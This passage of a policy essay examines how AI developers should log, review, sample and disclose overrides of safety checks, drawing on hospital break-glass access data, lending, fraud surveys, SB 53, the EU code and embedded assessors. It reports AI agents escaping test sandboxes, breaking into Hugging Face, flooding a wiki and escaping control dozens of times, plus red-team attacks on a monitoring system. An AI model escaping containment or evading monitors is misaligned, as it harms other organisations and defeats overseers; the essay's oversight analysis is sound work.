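Reviewers who can only write reports have little influence over a version that is already live. They should be able to order that the skipped test be run, end the override early, suspend someone's right to use overrides, and have the version withdrawn. All these steps add protection, so they should take effect immediately, and anyone who disagrees can appeal afterwards. Reviewers should have no power to remove a safeguard.

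A fix can be worth keeping even if the override was unjustified, so withdrawing it isn't always the best choice. If the engineers should have waited for the test on the account fix, then while the test runs, the reviewer should order the fallback that the approver chose beforehand.

Senior managers will sometimes be right to overrule the reviewer. But keeping a version live against the reviewer's order is another override, so it should have its own record, and the board's safety committee should receive a copy the same day.

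### Honest mistakes and abuse

Staff will report their own mistakes only if they expect fair treatment. Australia's rules make this harder. OAIC tells clinics that using emergency access by mistake counts as unauthorised access, which they must report to both the regulator and the agency. Unauthorised use can also lead to civil and criminal penalties. A manager who finds that a pharmacist misunderstood the button must therefore report it through the same channel as deliberate snooping. That may be one reason so few of the 16 organisations reported what they found, though OAIC didn't ask them why.

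Whether the engineer recorded the override honestly is a better test of abuse than how much harm followed. An engineer who invents an outage to meet a launch date has abused the override, even if nothing goes wrong. If the engineer misjudged a risk but truthfully wrote down the reason for the override, that is a mistake rather than abuse, even if the release exposes thousands of accounts.

| What the reviewer finds | What should follow |
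|---|---|
| Good reason, sound decision | Close the case |
| Honest record, poor decision | Explain the error and correct the guidance, with no punishment |
| The same error again after a warning | Suspend the right to use overrides and retrain the person |
| False reason, concealment or personal gain | Remove the right and begin disciplinary action |
| Pressure from a manager | Investigate the manager |

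A developer could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report within, say, a day of noticing it. The promise shouldn't cover false records or stop the reviewer from suspending someone's access while the facts are unclear. Critics of RaDonda Vaught's prosecution feared that staff would hide errors, and this promise is an easy way to reduce that risk. Some careless people will escape punishment, but that is probably worth accepting because the developer can fix a fault only if it knows about it.

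After a person's first unjustified override, the reviewer should tell them the same day what was wrong with it. In the hospital trial, nearly everyone stopped making unjustified overrides after a similar message. The few who continue can no longer claim they didn't know, so the reviewer should examine their other overrides too.

When many people make the same mistake, the procedure is more likely to be at fault than the people. Sixty-five Australian practices and pharmacies said they used emergency access with the patient's consent. Disciplining their staff would have achieved very little, because they needed another way to open a record when the patient agreed but couldn't remember the code.

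## Estimating how often overrides are misused

A developer that reviews its overrides will want to know how common misuse is. Four quantities are relevant, and none can substitute for another. People tend to answer with the override rate because it is the easiest of the four to count.

| Quantity | Which overrides count | What a reviewer needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | All of them | A complete log, and a count of the work that passed the check normally |
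| Unnecessary use | Those where the normal route would have worked in time | Knowledge of what else the person could have done |
| Improper use | Those with no reason that the rules allow, or with a false one | Independent evidence about the stated reason |
| Harm | Those that let through damage the check would probably have stopped | A record of what happened afterwards |

Suppose 1,000 versions pass a gate in a year, 40 of them by override. In 25 of those 40 cases the engineers could have waited, in two they invented the emergency, and in one the release exposed customers' data. The override rate is 4%, but 62.5% of the overrides were unnecessary, 5% were improper and 2.5% did harm. The harmful override may not be one of the improper ones, since an honest decision can still cause harm.

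Most of the evidence comes from hospital logs, which are a good measure of how often overrides are used and a rough measure of how often they are used unnecessarily. The logs are much less informative about improper use and harm.

### When the exception becomes the normal route

Norwegian hospitals usually let staff open the records of patients in their own department. *Beskrivelse av de tekniske tilgangsrettigheter i elektronisk pasientjournal*, a hospital's description of its access rights, covers an exception called *aktualisering*. An employee with this right can open any record within one branch of the hospital, such as psychiatry, but sees only the kinds of document they could normally read. The system logs the access.

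*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions to its access controls. Staff used them so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) reports, in rounded figures, that about 45% of users in that study had opened records this way and that about half of some 100,000 patient records were affected.

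Neither figure is an override rate. A record counts as affected if even one person opened it by exception and everyone else used the normal route. If 20 people opened each record and only 3.4% of all openings were exceptions, about half the records would still have at least one. The figures show that exceptions were widespread, which is enough to support the researchers' conclusion, but the share of accesses that were exceptions could be much lower than half.

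Rostad and Edsberg could not say how many of the exceptions were improper, because the log was too large to audit for misuse and many of the reasons were uninformative or came from a fixed menu. They found the informative reasons more useful for identifying which normal permissions staff lacked. Rostad's later doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that permissions should follow how care actually proceeds, so that staff need fewer exceptions.

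Poor control of ordinary access makes misuse even harder to count. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts and found that none systematically checked or followed up staff access to patient records. All four had written procedures, but at two, employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords. Anyone counting improper access there, however carefully, would sometimes have blamed the wrong person.

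The São João hospital in Porto, Portugal, had a far higher override rate. Portuguese law lets only a defined group of specialists read reports that contain genetic information. In May 2009 the hospital began showing everyone else a warning, which they could pass by choosing or typing a reason. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, reports that by the end of 2012 staff outside the group had opened genetic reports 3,071 times by override and authorised specialists had opened them 567 times, an override rate of 84%.

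Before the hospital introduced the warning, staff outside the group had also accounted for 84% of the openings. With a share that high, the list of who belongs to the group is probably wrong. The most common typed reason supports this. In 525 of 1,008 cases, the doctor wrote that they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. Those overrides may well have been medically appropriate, and a better list would have made them unnecessary.

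The warning did turn many people back. Staff outside the group tried to open a report 5,608 times and gave up in 45% of cases. The researchers count these as unauthorised accesses prevented, which may overstate the warning's effect. In 93% of the abandoned attempts the person closed the browser, and the researchers wonder whether some took the warning for an error and started again. Anyone who did so would count once as giving up and once as going ahead.

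### What people write when they must give a reason

A reviewer could count the bad reasons for overrides if staff recorded their reasons accurately, but the three people who used Porto's override most gave the same reason nearly every time. One chose "urgency" 134 times and almost never anything else. Another chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" all 131 times, and the third typed 124 times that they had ordered the test. Each seems to have found an answer that worked and kept using it. All three may have been telling the truth, but a reviewer can't learn much about a particular access from an answer that rarely changes. In the second case, someone could have checked years earlier whether the person belonged in the authorised group.

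The Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires, a larger hospital system, had the same trouble with typed reasons. Any staff member with a valid login could open any patient's record until July 2013, when the hospital introduced rules for normal access and required anyone outside them to give a reason in a pop-up window. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues) analysed 20.5 million accesses over the following year. About 15% of them, roughly three million, needed a reason.

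Staff typed their own reason in just over a million of those cases. Of these reasons, 52% were nonsense or unclear abbreviations, 19% came from nutrition staff, 12% concerned referrals and 12% concerned billing. The last three groups involved ordinary jobs that the rules did not cover, and the hospital planned to extend the rules to include them. So at least 43% of the typed reasons were for overrides that better rules could have made unnecessary.

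The nonsense answers are harder to interpret. Someone with something to hide might type random letters, but so might a busy nurse with a good reason for the override. The researchers suspect that many people just wanted to get past the window. Use of the typed option fell markedly in the second half of the year. The researchers think staff had moved to "patient under my care", a menu choice that took two clicks and that nobody verified, so the recorded reasons looked better but were not necessarily more accurate. A developer that sees "urgent" replaced by "customer outage" in its own records should check whether there were more outages.

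### What an unexplained access means

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes using software to search a hospital's data for an innocent explanation of each access to a patient's record, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor, instead of asking for a reason. People then examine only the accesses that remain unexplained. Large hospitals need some method of this kind, since the University of Michigan's health system logged more than four million accesses in one week.

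*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tried something similar on eight million accesses, also from a single week. It started with the rules hospitals use to flag risky behaviour, such as an employee opening the record of a relative or colleague. Some flags appeared more often than expected in theory. Five simple reasons could explain between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses.

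The percentages apply only to the flagged accesses, and they are minimums because the researchers tried only five reasons. They therefore do not show that most of the eight million accesses lacked a good reason. A nurse who covers a colleague's shift, for example, may have a good reason that does not appear in the appointment data. "Unexplained" means only that nobody has yet found a reason, so the case still needs examining.

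An explained access isn't necessarily proper, either. A doctor treating a famous patient has a reason to open the record, but may read old psychiatric notes out of curiosity. The share of accesses that are unexplained is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on misuse. An AI developer could similarly use software to match each override to an outage report or a security alert. That would save reviewers time, but it would miss an engineer who used a real outage as cover for an unrelated change.

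### Why most flagged cases are innocent

If misuse is rare, most of the accesses that even a good flag catches will be proper. Suppose 0.5% of 10,000 accesses are improper, and a flag catches 80% of the improper ones but also goes off for 5% of the proper ones. It will then flag 40 improper accesses and about 500 proper ones.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | about 498 | about 538 |
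| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,452 | about 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 538 flagged cases, about 7%, are improper. An auditor who treated every flagged case as misuse would report a rate of 5.4%, more than ten times the true rate. If each access came from a different person, the auditor would also wrongly accuse nearly 500 people.

Cutting false alarms improves the flag more than catching more offenders does. If the flag caught all 50 improper accesses, with the same false alarms, the improper share of flagged cases would rise from 7% to only 9%. If it still caught 40 but its false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the share would rise to 29%. If simple explanations cleared 43% of the original false alarms and none of the real cases, about 12% of the remaining flagged cases would be improper.

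The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with impressive test results. Yeng and colleagues tried several machine-learning methods on simulated hospital logs, and in the best arrangement three of them reached a precision of 0.998, meaning 99.8% of the cases they flagged were malicious. But precision depends on how much misuse the log contains, which researchers choose when they simulate one. The flag in the table has a precision of 7%, but this would rise to 87% in a log where 30% of accesses were improper.

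The table also includes ten improper accesses that the flag missed. An auditor who looks only at flagged cases will never find them, and also needs a random sample of unflagged accesses. The ten are so rare that the auditor would have to check about 2,450 unflagged accesses for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Denmark uses both methods, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*. The health service writes to patients when a GP or specialist who doesn't appear to be treating them has opened their data, and auditors regularly check a random sample of the logs. They find a low number of abuse cases each year, a few of which lead to a court sentence. This is mildly reassuring, but less so if the auditors check few entries.

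### How large a sample needs to be

If 2% of overrides are improper, the chance that all 50 in a random sample are proper is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. So the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one improper override. To raise that to 95%, the reviewer needs a sample of 149.

If a reviewer checks 50 overrides and finds no misuse, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

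The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every improper override. If the reviewer misses half of them by accepting plausible but false explanations, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 falls from 64% to about 39%, and the reviewer needs 299 cases instead of 149. Control staff at Société Générale repeatedly accepted false explanations, so a miss rate of one half isn't far-fetched. Past a certain point, reviewers gain more by checking each case more carefully than by enlarging the sample.

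Finding one improper override is much easier than estimating how many there are. If a sample of 149 overrides contains three improper ones, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%. A rise from three cases last year to five this year therefore isn't enough to conclude that misuse is growing.

### Fraud surveys and loan defaults

Finance also has figures on overrides, including one that people often quote misleadingly. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases, and the examiners named override of existing controls as the main weakness in about a fifth of them.

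That figure is the share of frauds that involved an override, not the share of overrides that were fraudulent. If a company made 10,000 overrides in a year and its only fraud was a theft that used one of them, overrides would be involved in 100% of its frauds, but only 0.01% of its overrides would be fraudulent. The survey also covers only frauds that somebody detected and an examiner investigated. Managers who can override a control can often hide the evidence too, so frauds of this kind may be under-represented. The survey is good evidence that overrides matter in fraud, but it can't provide a misuse rate.

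Lenders have a better method, because they can track how each decision turns out. Many give every applicant a credit score and normally refuse anyone below a cutoff. A loan officer can still approve someone who falls short, perhaps because the score reflects an old debt that the applicant has since paid. Lenders call this a low-side override. They record which loans were approved this way and later compare how often those borrowers and other borrowers default.

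To judge its officers' overrides, a lender should compare defaults among override borrowers with the number expected from those borrowers' credit scores. Suppose 3% of its 10,000 ordinary borrowers default, while 24 of its 200 override borrowers do, or 12%. That is four times the ordinary rate, but people with low scores are likelier to default anyway. If borrowers with those scores normally default 8% of the time, the lender should have expected 16 defaults. Chance alone would produce 24 or more only about 3% of the time, so the officers were probably choosing borrowers who were riskier than their scores indicated. If only ten had defaulted, the officers would have been choosing well, even though their borrowers still defaulted more often than ordinary ones.

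The 8% is the weak point of the estimate because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It has to take the figure from older loans or from other lenders' experience. Comparing individual officers can also mislead. If a lender tests 20 equally good officers, each with a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

Counting defaults also misses some misuse. An officer who approves a friend's loan has acted improperly even if the friend repays it in full. To find such cases, a lender still has to read the loan files.

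### Counting overrides at an AI developer

Public information doesn't yet allow a similar calculation for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their rules and detailed accounts of particular failures, but those documents don't include the number of times staff overrode a gate or the number of overrides a reviewer later rejected. Anthropic's reports of noteworthy departures from its safeguards could become a partial list of overrides, although the company decides what is noteworthy. Hospital rates are a poor substitute because a doctor who opens a record and an executive who releases a model face very different pressures.

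A developer can measure how often its own overrides are misused, and for major gates it can review every override instead of a sample, because there will probably be a few dozen a year at most. If a developer makes 100 overrides and two are improper, a random sample of 50 has about a 75% chance of including at least one of the two. Reviewing all 100 would take perhaps another 50 hours, and the reviewer would see both.

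Reviewers will miss some improper overrides. The developer can estimate how many by having two people judge every case without talking to each other. Suppose the first finds four improper overrides and the second finds three, with two cases on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's four, which suggests that the second reviewer's three cases are about half of the true total. The estimated total is therefore six, and the reviewers found five between them, so they missed about one. This works only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If the same forged outage report fools them both, the estimate will be too low.

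Measuring harm takes longer. For six months after every release, whether or not its checks were overridden, the developer should record what went wrong, including any incidents and whether engineers had to withdraw the version. It should then compare emergency fixes that skipped tests with emergency fixes that went through the full tests, because emergency fixes are riskier than planned releases.

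With so few overrides, a year without incidents is weak evidence that they are safe. Suppose 3% of fully tested fixes cause an incident, but 10% of overridden ones do. A developer with 12 overrides a year would still have a 28% chance of seeing no incidents from them. After such a year, the true incident rate for overridden fixes could still be as high as 22%. It would take several years of records to show that the overrides were reasonably safe, and by then the models and the tests would have changed.

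A developer can get a faster answer by running the skipped test after the release to find out what it would have caught. A lender can't go back and lend to the people it refused. The developer can then compare the results with the estimates people made at the time. Suppose engineers put the chance of a serious fault at 1% in each of 20 overrides, which predicts 0.2 faults in total. If the tests later find two, it is much more likely that the estimates were too low than that the engineers were unlucky, because accurate estimates would lead to two or more faults less than 2% of the time. The developer should then raise the default estimate for that check before the next emergency.

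## Telling regulators, outside assessors and the public

An internal reviewer's calculations can all be correct and still have no effect if the chief executive ordered the override, because the reviewer's salary and access to records depend on people who answer to that executive. Going to the board may help, but directors get most of their information about a company from its managers. OpenAI's independent directors, for instance, learned of a test of GPT-4 in India from an employee rather than management.

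A chief executive can't dismiss a regulator, and regulators can demand documents. An assessor who visits several developers can tell when one overrides its checks far more than the others. Sometimes outsiders need the information to protect themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and shut down a break-in by OpenAI's models days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Outsiders can't replace the internal reviewer, though, because they usually hear about an override late and know less about the software than the engineers do.

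Outsiders now get some information under laws in California and the EU, but it is mostly about harm and rarely about the overrides that may lead to it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risks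 from its internal use of its models.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
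- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

An override is not on the list of incidents that developers must report. If an executive skips the biology tests before a release and nobody is hurt, the developer has nothing to report. The override may still be illegal, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

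Whether an override breaks the law therefore depends largely on what the framework allows, and the developer writes the framework. OpenAI's framework lets leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so a release against the group's advice would probably comply. A developer that promises never to make exceptions takes a greater legal risk than one that reserves the right to make them freely. This creates a poor incentive, which the state could correct by requiring every framework to specify who may grant exceptions and how the company will disclose them.

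The law's ban on misleading statements may apply to more overrides. If a developer skipped a test that its framework requires and then published a report implying that it had run the test, the report would be a separate violation unless the developer made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. An override log entry for the skipped test would make that defence very hard to sustain.

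SB 53 is also useful when a senior manager is the problem. It bars developers from punishing safety staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that they reasonably believe the company has broken this law or created a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must offer these staff an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. An employee could therefore report the chief executive's override to the board without the chief executive receiving a copy.

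These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who sees a manager skip a test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, but from January 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries that combine the reports and remove names.

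Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which are small. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties. Developers probably worry more about bad publicity.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed the main gap in the law. OpenAI had no duty to report it, because it killed or injured nobody and did no catastrophic damage. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but developers still wouldn't have to tell anyone before running a test with the safeguards off, when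 a warning is more useful than after a break-in.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. By the time a company releases one of its most powerful models in the EU, it must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining how the company assessed the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable.

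The code allows this report to be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. This is the closest the code comes to an emergency override, but it delays only the full report. The company must still have assessed the risks before the release.

Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It can report later only in exceptional circumstances.

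An override by itself isn't an incident under the code either. But at least once a year, a company must assess whether it has followed its own framework and list any departures, with the reasons. The list should include overrides that broke the framework, but not necessarily those it permitted. OpenAI promises to draw up a plan to correct any departures it finds.

| What happens | California's SB 53 | EU code |
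|---|---|---|
| An override that the framework permits, with no harm | No report | No incident report, but the model report must justify the remaining risk |
| An override that breaks the framework, with no harm | No incident report, but a penalty of up to $1 million | The company lists it in its own assessment |
| An override that leads to a serious cybersecurity breach | Report only if the breach causes injury or catastrophic harm | Report within 5 days |
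| An override that leads to a death | Report within 15 days if, for example, the developer lost control of the model | Report within 10 days |
| A looser rule that makes an override unnecessary | Publish the change within 30 days | Send the new framework to the AI Office within 5 business days |

Some events fit none of the categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. That was not clearly a security breach or serious harm.

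The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, may soon test how far these rules reach. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the limit would be $300 million.

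The companies may have a defence. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU's rules are weakest at the stage when developers most often switch off safeguards.

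### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to satisfy the law. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It rates how dangerous a model is in tiers from one to three. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

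OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

The newer framework's wording gives both sides some support. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and has defined none for manipulation. But elsewhere it says, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk.

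The missing tier for cyberattacks matters least because OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and the definition of that level closely matches tier three in the newer document. The public therefore got the same information under another name. The missing tier for loss of control is more serious. The Preparedness Framework tracks whether a model can speed up AI research, which OpenAI counts as part of this risk, but it sets no danger levels for a model's ability to evade monitoring, the ability that worried people after the Hugging Face break-in.

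If OpenAI assessed that ability under the newer framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the result. If it decided that an assessment wasn't appropriate or practicable, it made an exception, and outsiders can't judge that exception without knowing the reason. A phrase like "where practicable" can therefore let a developer skip a safety check without recording an override. Developers should publish their reason each time they rely on such a phrase.

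A dispute in February concerned similar wording. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have applied extra safeguards to a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its rule required them only for models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may well have meant this from the start, but it published the clarification only when the model was ready to launch.

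No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on any of these allegations. But California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over its testing. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or oversight, failed to follow its internal policies, and misled the public. The title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. According to Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

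In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Even with subpoena powers, the state apparently couldn't get a full list of incidents within a few months, and journalists and customers don't have those powers.

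### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors can find things out much sooner. They work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two trials. In March 2026 one person from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The assessors couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

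Both companies have since made broader arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced that six METR staff would get employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

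Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff may have similar access, but they don't have similar authority. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't remove the examiner after a critical report. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, so METR's independence depends partly on how embarrassing it would be for Anthropic to end the arrangement.

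A company can redact much of the evidence in an outside assessment even when it can't change the conclusions. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers had to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of what it was based on.

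METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published, and mentioned differences between an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of such drafts confidential. METR agreed and did not change its conclusions. A company could redact an override record for the same reason, since it is also an internal document from before a release.

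It is also unclear whether the assessors can see override records. Charnock and colleagues want them to examine "permissions", but mainly those that limit what AI agents can do. Their examples of useful documents include test results, agent logs and incident reports. At Anthropic, assessors with employee-like access might see an override log that ordinary staff can read, but not one that only auditors can open. At OpenAI, it depends on each assessor's scope, and a group that studies how models behave may have no reason to ask which executive waived a test.

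Every agreement should therefore name the override log, the list of standing exemptions and the settings that determine when a test counts as failed. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give assessors anything they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. They also recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, in which the assessors say whether any redactions affect their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board or, if other mechanisms fail, to a government body. Access to a government body matters most when the board has already approved the override.

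Illinois has gone further than California. Its SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance with the law every year, as Charnock and colleagues note. An auditor who must say whether a company followed its framework would have good reason to ask about every exception to it.

### What developers and government agencies publish by choice or by rule

Developers also disclose some lapses voluntarily. Anthropic's list of the four ways it fell short of its own policy is still a good model because it included even a trivial delay. But the company chose what to include, so readers can't tell whether it left out anything worse.

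Outside pressure seems to prompt the more serious disclosures. OpenAI described its role in the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face announced the hack, and Anthropic searched its records only after that. After confirming the wiki incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment and promised a framework within weeks. According to The Next Web, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks earlier and said nothing.

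Any deadline in such a framework should run from the moment an employee first notices the problem. If it runs from when managers decide to call the problem an incident, they can postpone it for as long as they like. OpenAI's promise concerns how its models misbehave, and it would also need to cover overrides, which are decisions by its staff.

US government agencies already have to disclose waivers of AI safeguards, which are closer to overrides. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a public benefit. The safeguards include testing before use and an assessment of the effects. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a specific system, but only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede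 critical operations.

The agency must keep a central record of these waivers and publish a summary of each, with its justification. A citizen can therefore learn that an agency skipped a safeguard even if no harm followed, which neither SB 53 nor the EU code guarantees. The rule doesn't cover national security systems, and each agency judges its own waivers. The summaries also come out too slowly to inform the public during an emergency. Still, the rule shows that an organisation can tell the public about exceptions without publishing every technical detail.

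Every quarter, an AI developer could publish how many times it overrode each serious check, how many times the check ran normally, and a short account of each override. If there were no overrides, it should say so, and an embedded assessor should confirm this from the release system. The developer can delay an account until engineers have fixed any weakness it would reveal. For example, a developer that has just released an untested biology filter shouldn't announce this to people who might attack it.

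### Whether disclosure would make staff hide overrides

Critics of compulsory disclosure usually object that it backfires. Staff who expect the press to report their decision may hide an override, call it something else, or refuse to make one when users need it. Hiding overrides and avoiding them require different remedies, and there is evidence on both from hospitals.

American hospitals rely on staff to report incidents that harm patients. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared these reports with patients' medical records and estimated that the reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm to patients covered by Medicare. Hospital managers said that in 62% of all cases staff hadn't regarded the event as something to report, and that in another 25% staff usually reported such events but hadn't done so this time. Fear of punishment was not the managers' main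 explanation.

A companion report examined states that required hospitals to report serious events to the government. About 12% of harmful events nationwide met a state's reporting criteria, but hospitals reported only 1%. Most of the unreported events had never entered the hospitals' own systems, so the inspector general concluded that hospitals had more likely failed to identify them than knowingly withheld them.

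Many events go unreported inside the hospital before any outsider is involved, which weakens the claim that disclosure rules cause most of the silence. Fear may still be important, because managers may not know why their staff stay silent, or may prefer a more flattering explanation. In Australia, the law required organisations to report misuse of emergency access to health records to the regulator, but most of those that found misuse didn't say they had reported it.

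An AI developer can solve much of the problem with software, because a release system can log an override as it happens, whereas harm to a patient isn't logged automatically. If the public count comes from that log, an engineer can't keep an override out of the count by staying silent. The log would still miss cases where someone circumvented the check or relabelled the release, so the assessor should confirm the count.

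Fear of punishment matters more for the parts of a report that only people can supply, such as why they thought waiting was worse. Since 2004, Danish law has required hospital staff to report patient safety incidents but has barred employers and authorities from punishing them for making the report. An AI developer could similarly publish the job title of whoever approved an override and give engineers' names only to the reviewer. Executives should get less privacy, because outsiders need to know when the chief executive overruled the safety staff.

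There is better evidence that publicity makes people avoid risky but useful decisions. Some American states publish death rates for procedures that open blocked heart arteries. Karen Joynt and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2012 that 37.7% of Medicare patients with heart attacks had the procedure in three such states, compared with 42.7% in states that didn't publish. The gap was also marked among some of the sickest patients, whose deaths might have worsened a doctor's figures. Overall death rates were similar, so the doctors may have avoided some procedures that would have done little good. Publication wasn't assigned at random, so other differences between the states may explain part of the gap.

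The earlier example of the stolen accounts gives a rough idea of how many justified overrides publication could deter and still be worthwhile. In that example, a justified override saved 46 accounts on average (96 minus 50), and a mistaken one lost 54. Suppose a developer makes 40 such overrides a year, 30 justified and ten mistaken, and publication deters half of the mistaken ones, which saves 270 accounts. If publication also deters one in ten of the justified overrides, 138 accounts are lost, so it is still worthwhile. If it deters one in five, 276 are lost, slightly more than the 270 saved.

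Nobody has measured these proportions at an AI developer, but the developer can influence them. Publishing refusals and delays as well as overrides would help, because an engineer who waits while criminals break into accounts should also have to explain that decision. For steps that only add protection, such as withdrawing a model, the developer could publish just the total. A confidential report to the assessor within a day or two would also attract less publicity than an immediate announcement, and would still reach someone the chief executive doesn't employ.

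## A worked example: an urgent fix that skips part of the evaluations

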